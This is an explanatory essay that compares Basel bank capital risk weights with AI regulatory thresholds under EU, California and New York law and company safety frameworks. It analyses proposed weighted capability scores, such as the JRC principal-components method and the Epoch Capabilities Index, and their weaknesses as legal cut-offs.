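# Risk-weighted capability scores for AI and the lessons of bank capital rules

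## How bank capital rules and AI thresholds work

A risk-weighted capability score is a proposed way of deciding how strictly to regulate an AI model. Someone tests the model on a set of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, multiplies each result by a weight for how much harm the ability could do, and adds up the products. The developer's legal obligations rise with the total. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors have used similar weights since 1988 to decide how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, and where experience has shown how such a rule can go wrong. AI regulators have so far built a quite different system.

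### Capital, risk weights and the ratio

A bank gets most of its money from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay in full. The rest is capital, which belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Capital is a source of funding, though people often mistake it for a reserve of cash. A bank with 300 of assets and 12 of capital has funded the other 288 with borrowed money. If its assets lose 12 in value, the owners lose their entire investment, and any further loss falls on others, often the state.

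Owners left to themselves tend to choose a thin layer, since the same profit spread over less of their own money is a better return. Hence a legal minimum. The crudest version would be a flat share of all assets, but a flat share charges a bank as much for holding government bonds as for lending to restaurants, and a bank under that rule has a reason to prefer the restaurants. Risk weights are meant to fix this. A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset's value before calculating how much capital it needs. Add up the assets after weighting and the result is the bank's risk-weighted assets. With a minimum of 8%, a simple bank looks like this:

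| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 | 12 |

A bank's capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with 150 in risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least 12 in capital.

Suppose a tenth of the company loans default and the bank recovers nothing. Capital falls from 12 to 2. Risk-weighted assets also fall, from 150 to 140, but the bank now needs 11.2 in capital and is 9.2 short, so it must raise new money from shareholders or shed assets. The bank is still solvent, and the minimum exists so that supervisors can step in at this stage, while the depositors' money is intact.

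The weights also give banks an incentive to hold assets with lower weights. Moving 10 from company loans to mortgages frees 0.4 of capital, which the owners can use elsewhere. If mortgages really are half as risky, the rule is working as intended. If they aren't, the bank has cut its requirement without cutting its risk in proportion, which is called weight arbitrage. The leverage ratio is a cruder measure that leaves out the weights. It is capital divided by total exposure, here 12 over 300, or 4%. If the bank swapped all its company loans for government bonds, its weighted requirement would fall from 12 to 4, but its total exposure would stay at 300.

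### Basel I, II and III

These rules come from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors that agrees on minimum standards. Countries turn these standards into law and may set stricter ones. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*.

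Basel I, of July 1988, responded to supervisors' concern, raised by the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, that the big international banks were getting thinner on capital as their risks grew. It was also meant to address differences in national requirements, which gave banks in lenient countries a competitive advantage. The accord required capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and it spread beyond the Committee's members to virtually every country with internationally active banks. It had only a handful of weights, including those in the table of 0% for the governments of developed countries, 50% for home loans and 100% for companies. It covered only credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay, as the Bundesbank's *Basel framework* page notes. An amendment in 1996 added market risk, the risk of losses when the prices of traded holdings move, and for the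 first time let banks use their own models to calculate a requirement.

The Committee released Basel II in June 2004, after almost six years of preparation, to make the weights fit the risks. Under Basel I, a loan to the soundest company in the country carried the same 100% weight as a loan to one close to bankruptcy, so banks had no regulatory reason to prefer the first. The new accord had three "pillars": minimum requirements, a supervisor's review of each bank's own assessment, and public disclosure so that investors could apply pressure. Under the first pillar, a bank could use the standardised approach, with weights set by the regulator and often tied to credit ratings, or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate its requirement from its own estimates of risk. The Bank for International Settlements describes the aim as "rewarding and encouraging continued improvements in risk measurement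 and control", and the reward was often a lower capital requirement. Regulators were relying on banks with better measurement to also report honestly what they measured.

Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, which banks had entered with too much debt and too few assets they could quickly turn into cash. The 2010 package required more and higher-quality capital, mostly common shares. It added a buffer that restricts payouts to shareholders when a bank dips into it, a second buffer for credit booms, a leverage ratio and two liquidity requirements. In 2017 the Committee completed Basel III with reforms to the risk weights themselves. At the height of the crisis many people had "lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted capital ratios", in the words of the same history, and the Committee's own studies had found worrying variation in how banks calculated them. So it constrained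 the internal models and put an output floor under their results. The Committee kept risk weighting but no longer expected finer weights to be enough by themselves.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

AI regulators started with a yes-or-no question, whether a model is advanced enough to need special rules. Most laws use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train the model. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it trains on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it trains on 20 trillion. The European Union's threshold falls between these two figures, although the two models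 would probably be hard to tell apart in use.

A paper from the Institute for Law & AI, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, explains why lawmakers like compute as a measure. Capability tends to rise with compute, regulators can verify the figure, and developers can estimate it before a training run begins, so they know in advance whether the law will cover them. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the measure can be inaccurate at either step.

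A capability threshold, the level of tested or judged ability at which a developer must add safeguards, removes one of those steps. But someone has to run the tests and decide what counts as passing, and no one can test a model before it exists.

Two American attempts show lawmakers wavering between the approaches. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In effect, this was a risk weight that counted each operation on biological data a thousand times as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, the May 2024 version of a bill called SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, even if it needed less compute. After complaints that the bill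 would stifle innovation, legislators removed this second test, which would have covered more models as training methods improved. They also added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold for the lower tier of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, in a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the amount needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider in this tier must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information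 to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

A model can enter the upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In principle this is a capability threshold, which the Commission must assess with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. In practice it depends mostly on cumulative compute, because the law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page, includes compute used for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training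 of an existing model).

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end when it informs the provider that it has accepted. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties count from the day the model met the threshold.

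The European Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, even if the model is below the 10^25 threshold. It must weigh the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission has also advised that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. This annex is the closest thing in current AI law to a weighted capability score, since officials must consider several indicators together. But the indicators have no set weights and are not combined into a total, and the only result is a yes-or-no decision on whether the model belongs in the upper tier.

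The European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the AI Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026, still showed a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in late November. The Commission can change the figure without reopening the Act, through a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act, and Article 51 directs it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, so a score of some kind could enter EU law without a new statute.

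It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to designate models. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. Second-hand reports of a designation should carry little weight until the model appears on that list or the Commission publishes a decision. A model can also enter the upper tier without designation by passing 10^25, which is easy to confuse with being designated.

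Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave; the extract in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* has the wording. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. None of these duties sets a numerical requirement like the 8% in bank capital rules. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that providers may sign to show that they comply. Formal technical standards would give them a stronger legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its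 research service keeps updated.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

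### California and New York

California succeeded on its second attempt, when Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, again counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and face most of its requirements.

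Every covered developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

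California requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These may come in several tiers, and each company chooses its own. A developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it has therefore complied, while one that sets a strict threshold and misses it may face a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles the California law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a trigger of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would align it with California's law and replace the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 its duties do not yet bind anyone. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents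 within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act contains nothing like a capital ratio, but the amended version puts its oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and works with capital ratios routinely.

### The companies' own frameworks

These laws leave capability thresholds to companies, and the largest developers set out theirs in documents they began publishing in 2023. Each company picks a few areas in which a model could do severe harm, describes in words a level of ability that would be dangerous in each, tests its models for signs of that level, and lists the safeguards it will add once a model reaches it. The safeguards are mostly protections against misuse, such as filters and monitoring, and security against theft of the model.

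Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based its AI Safety Levels on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. The third level was for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. When Anthropic first applied that level, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out and was acting as a precaution. That is a sensible way to treat an uncertain test, but it means that the move to the third level depended on the company's judgement rather than on a measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

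The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" could open routes that did not exist before, and needs safeguards during development.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar areas. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The framework pairs the levels with early-warning tests, which should alert the company before a model reaches one.

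All three frameworks treat each area separately. A model that falls just short of the thresholds in biology, cyber and self-improvement triggers none of the safeguards tied to crossing them, although it may well worry people more than a model that barely crosses the cyber threshold and is weak elsewhere. A bank's capital requirement, by contrast, adds up across its assets, and one attraction of a weighted score is that it would add up across areas in the same way.

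European law also relies on the companies' thresholds, since the Code of Practice asks its signatories to define their own tiers of systemic risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. She would have providers disclose their choices, such as when to stop testing, without dictating them. This is milder than a common score, which would make comparison possible by removing most of those choices.

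### Continuous requirements and steps

A bank needs 0.08 more capital if it makes one more company loan of 1, and 8 more if it makes a hundred of them. The requirement applies from the first loan and keeps rising as the bank takes on more risk. By contrast, a European developer that goes from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes on all four duties of Article 55 at once. If its next model uses a hundred times as much compute, it has the same four duties, though the AI Office may well expect more thorough work on each.

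Bank capital rules also have sharp steps. Assets fall into classes, so a loan's weight can jump when it moves from one class to another, and a bank either meets the 8% minimum or falls below it. AI rules, meanwhile, have more than one step: Europe has two tiers, California and New York add a revenue test to the compute test, and company frameworks have two or more levels. Still, the capital requirement affects a bank's owners in nearly every lending decision, while AI rules affect a developer mainly near a threshold, where a small change in the model, or in how someone measures it, makes a large legal difference.

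A weighted capability score would make requirements rise gradually with capability instead of jumping at thresholds. Bank supervisors had an easier start than AI regulators would, because a bank's assets and losses are both measured in money. If mortgages are weighted at 50% and company loans at 100%, then $100 of each adds up to $150 of risk-weighted assets. Tests of biological knowledge and hacking skill have no common unit that would let regulators add their scores in this way.

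## Combining many capability tests into one weighted score

A single score can combine tests that have no common unit, as when schools average a pupil's marks in French and physics. People find the average meaningful, even though they wouldn't call it a quantity of anything. Scoring AI models this way requires choosing the tests, putting their results on one scale, weighting them and, where the law requires a yes-or-no answer, setting a threshold.

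Two methods are detailed enough to examine. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed one for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The research group Epoch AI publishes the other, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and updates it as new models come out. Both measure how capable a model is in general. A regulator who wanted to measure danger instead would have to change the weights and probably the arithmetic.

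### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The AI Act's upper tier is for models with high-impact capabilities, which officials so far mostly infer from training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models for these capabilities. Their report is outside advice and does not bind the Commission, and they leave open whether their method would be a suitable tool under Article 51.

The proposed score starts with a basket of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking. A benchmark qualifies if researchers generally accept it (more than 100 citations would be one sign), if it measures general abilities or a skill not covered by the others, and if developers can access all of it. Running it should not cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. The best models must also have room to improve, so the proposal excludes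 any benchmark on which the top three models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

The suggested basket has six benchmarks, none of which tests hacking or weapons-making. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options across many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics problem set, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test longer tasks in software and machine-learning engineering, and the proposal uses only a subset of each because they are expensive to run.

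### How principal components analysis sets the weights

A regulator following the proposal would keep a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues built a trial version with 33 models and the first four benchmarks. They calculated the weights from this table using principal components analysis, a standard technique for reducing many correlated measurements to a few numbers.

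With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with one benchmark on each axis. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud running up to the right. Principal components analysis finds the line along which the dots spread out most, called the first principal component. A model's score is its position along that line. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions and can't be drawn, but the calculation is the same.

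Before looking for the line, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting the average result and dividing by the spread. Otherwise a benchmark with widely scattered results would dominate the rest. The score is then

Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models, sᵢ is the spread, and pᵢ is how far the line leans towards that benchmark. Once the table is fixed, everything except xᵢ is a constant, and the formula shrinks to something a developer could work out on a pocket calculator. The developer multiplies its model's MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, the MATH-level-5 result by 2.30 and the HumanEval result by 1.98, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

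OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, which gives a combined score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded coefficients. After standardising, the four weights are nearly equal, at 26%, 25%, 25% and 23%. GPQA-diamond has a much larger coefficient than HumanEval mostly because the models' results on it were closer together, so each point of difference means more. As Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, the method therefore gives something very close to a plain average of the standardised results. They offer a simpler version in which each benchmark runs from 0 to 1 and the weights come either from the same analysis or from the regulator's own view of what matters.

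The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the models in the trial. The proposal discards the second and third, which account for 18% and 6%. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model belongs with the most advanced ones, but it loses information about uneven abilities, such as being excellent at code and mediocre at science. A model with uneven abilities may be just the kind a regulator worries about.

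### The cut-off and its weak points

To draw the line, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration, and suggested that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Some rows of the trial table show how the method works, and also how it fails:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
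|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came third from bottom because it kept using up its token allowance before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears to have beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at hard mathematics. This is almost certainly an error, perhaps in one of the few cells that the authors filled in by statistical estimate. They describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real system would need far more rigour. Because the weights are calculated from the whole table, an error in one row can also affect the scores in others.

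A bad test run could also exempt a powerful model early on, because the proposal tests in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt immediately. The expensive tests are run only on models that also score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. (These percentages are only illustrative.) DeepSeek-R1, with its score of 49.9%, would have been exempt at the first stage.

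Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when the inputs change. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Removing MMLU-Pro gave a tau of 0.91, meaning that 23 of the 528 pairs switched order. Removing both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval reversed 53 pairs. Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points reversed nine pairs. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call the analysis preliminary.

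That seems right for ranking models. A legal cut-off is more demanding, because it matters which pairs of models change places. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, and two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above that score. That difference is less than the smallest error tested. Any cut-off has this problem, including compute thresholds, but a developer can count its computing operations fairly exactly, whereas test results vary with the wording of the prompt and by chance between runs.

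Hobbhahn and colleagues list other limitations. They have not fully shown that the components are interpretable. Earlier studies using similar methods found between one and three dominant factors in models' test results, but models and benchmarks change so quickly that this structure may not be stable. A basket also measures only the capabilities its benchmarks test, so coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

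### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components analysis needs a score for every model on every test, but many scores are missing from real tables of AI results. Developers choose which tests to run, and nobody runs a 2026 benchmark on every model from 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles these gaps with methods from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

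The technique is item response theory. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model has an ability and a benchmark has a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is its score on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected result is 50%. A more able model should do better, and the slope determines how quickly the expected result rises with ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when their ability is near its difficulty, but is of little use for comparing much weaker or much stronger ones.

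A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the available results. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them, so nobody needs to invent the missing results. A model must have at least four results between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% are little help in estimating its ability. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

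The method also gives a range for each score. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which starts with almost no assumption about an AI system's ability and uses the test results to calculate a probability for each possible value. The published score is the average of those values, weighted by probability, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. An earlier version refitted the index many times on resampled data. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, writes that the change was meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

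The ranges are wide for legal purposes. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which still used the resampling method, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If a law had set a cut-off at 160, four models would have been above it (Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol), all with intervals extending below 160. Another three would have been just under it, with intervals extending above. A regulator could impose duties only when a model is almost certainly above the cut-off, or impose them unless the developer can show that the model is almost certainly below it. At the frontier, this choice would decide more cases than the cut-off itself.

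The top scores have since risen. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the interval around Fable 5's score equals about five and a half months of progress.

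GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison. New results or the new statistical method could explain the difference. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data, because each update recalculates all scores together. This is harmless on a leaderboard, but if a law based duties on the scores, a company could gain or lose duties because someone else released a model.

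According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses its own version of the index to track how fast capabilities are advancing, and introduced it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, as the companion page *Epoch AI* explains. Two companies that use the same formula would therefore also need a good number of tests in common for their scores to be comparable.

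### What a point on the index is worth

If obligations rise with the score, the size of a point matters as much as the ranking. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year is a sevenfold increase in task length. A rule that added one unit of obligation per point would add 14 units that year, while a rule proportional to task length would multiply the obligation by seven.

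The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that the spacing of the index comes from modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This seems correct, and it matters little when the index is used to rank models or spot changes of pace. But it is a serious problem for a rule that sets requirements in proportion to the score, because doubling a model's score does not mean doubling its capability or risk, whereas a bank that doubles its company loans does double the money it has at risk.

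### Weights from correlation and weights from harm

A risk weight of 50% on mortgages and 100% on company loans implies that mortgages need half as much capital per euro to cover their losses. Supervisors can check whether this is right against the amounts borrowers failed to repay. The two AI methods base their weights on how test results vary together, so those weights are not estimates of harm.

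The first principal component of a set of test scores can give a dangerous capability no weight. Suppose AI models are tested on science, coding and weapons-making. Their science and coding scores have a correlation of 0.8, and their weapons-making scores are uncorrelated with either. The first principal component then weights science and coding equally, gives weapons-making zero weight, and explains 60% of the variation. A real weapons test would correlate somewhat with general ability and get some weight, but that weight would still reflect the correlation and not the number of people who might die. Adding more coding tests would also pull the component further towards coding, even though coding had become no more dangerous.

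Item response theory has a similar limitation. A benchmark influences a model's score most when its slope is steep and its difficulty is close to the model's ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for its cyber version (*Domain-specific ECI*). An earlier form of this cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). An obligation tied to the general index would have barely reflected the model's cyber capabilities, which worried people most.

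Even among ordinary skills, how models rank depends on the tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the general index and scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering Lee gives it 164 and Fable 5.1 167. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports on a rival composite score, ranks Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra overall but below it in robotics and in building 3D experiences.

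Correlation is still a reasonable basis for what Hobbhahn and colleagues set out to do. The AI Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a general score can measure that. General ability can also reasonably serve as a rough proxy for danger, since a model that reasons and codes better will usually be better at misuse too, and general benchmarks are cheap and plentiful. But the term "risk weights" implies a closer measure of danger than general ability provides.

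### Where harm-based weights could come from

For a given ability, the expected harm from a model is roughly

number of attempts × added chance of success × damage per success

A regulator can learn something from a good test about how likely an attempt to cause harm is to succeed. The test could compare how often people succeed at a harmful task with and without the model. The regulator needs other evidence to estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Even the chance of success is hard to infer from benchmarks, because test performance carries over imperfectly to messier work. Hong reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

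Cyber is probably the best-documented domain, because attacks are frequent and organisations keep public records of software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI used those records to look for an effect of Mythos Preview. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could be due to spending rather than the model's capability, since Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding such flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

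Those figures also count flaws that defenders found and could fix, and finding those flaws can prevent harm. A cyber weight would need data on damage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed in October to new Epoch data on whether advancing cyber capabilities are affecting people's lives, which is the right question. Even with a good record of incidents over time, the regulator would still have to work out which attacks used AI, which model they used, and whether the attackers would have succeeded without it.

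Records of past attacks are little help in estimating biological risk. If no AI-assisted biological attack has caused mass deaths in the past three years, and such attacks occur at a constant average rate, we can rule out only rates above about one a year with 95% confidence. Even one attack a decade would be disastrous, and that rate is consistent with the record. Banks estimating mortgage risk, by contrast, have thousands of defaults to count even in a good year.

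That leaves expert judgement, whose effect on the weights can be shown with invented numbers. If experts agree that AI-assisted hacking will cost $10 billion a year and that a biological attack would cost $1 trillion, they may still put the yearly chance of such an attack anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The expected yearly cost of biological attacks is then between $1 billion and $50 billion, and biology's share of the two weights is between 9% and 83%. The simplified version of the Joint Research Centre proposal allows this kind of weighting, since it lets the regulator set weights by importance, perhaps based on expert consensus. This would make the purpose of the weights clear, but every interested party could lobby over them, and there would be no record of losses to settle the disagreement.

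### Average, sum or maximum

Suppose a regulator settles on weights of 0.4 for cyber, 0.3 for biology and 0.3 for AI research (the ability to speed up the development of AI itself), and that models with a total of 50 or more take on extra duties. Three imaginary models get these results:

| Model | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Weighted total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 90 | 20 | 20 | 48 | 90 |
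| Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong all-rounder | 90 | 85 | 85 | 87 | 90 |

If 90 means that a model can break into well-defended networks and 50 means that it can do nothing very alarming, the hacker is clearly the more dangerous of the first two. Yet the duties apply only to the generalist. The result also depends on a small difference in a weight that nobody knows precisely. The generalist totals 50 whatever the weights are, while the hacker's total is 20 plus 70 times the cyber weight, which passes 50 once that weight exceeds 0.43. Reasonable experts differed by much more than that in the biology example, by a factor of more than ten.

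When the weights add up to 1, as here, a weighted sum and a weighted average are the same number. They differ once somebody adds a test. If a model scores 90 in cyber and the regulator adds biology and AI research, where the model scores 20 in each, its unweighted sum rises from 90 to 130 and its average falls from 90 to 43. In an average, weakness in one domain offsets strength in another, so a developer could lower its model's score by adding domains in which the model is poor.

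The Basel rules add up a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a safe asset never offsets a risky one. The bank described earlier, with 100 each of government bonds, mortgages and company loans, had risk-weighted assets of 150 and an average weight of 50%. If it buys another 100 of government bonds at a weight of 0%, the average falls to 37.5%, but its risk-weighted assets are still 150 and it still needs 12 in capital.

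A weighted capability score can add up weighted amounts as bank capital rules do and still fail as in the example, because test results, unlike loans, are capped. A bank that makes twice as many risky loans needs twice the capital for them. In the scheme above, however, cyber can contribute at most 40 points (0.4 × 100), so a model that is perfect at hacking and useless at everything else could never reach the cut-off. Removing the cut-off and letting duties rise smoothly with the total would help, but it would only raise the hacking model's burden from zero to 96% of the generalist's.

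Taking the maximum solves this. The hacker scores 90, the generalist scores 50, and a poor result in biology makes no difference. The companies' safety frameworks, with their separate thresholds, already come close to this approach. But the strong all-rounder in the bottom row of the table also scores 90, although it could do serious damage in three ways and the hacker in only one. A maximum also avoids only the adding and not the weighting problem, because somebody still has to decide that 90 in cyber is as alarming as 90 in biology.

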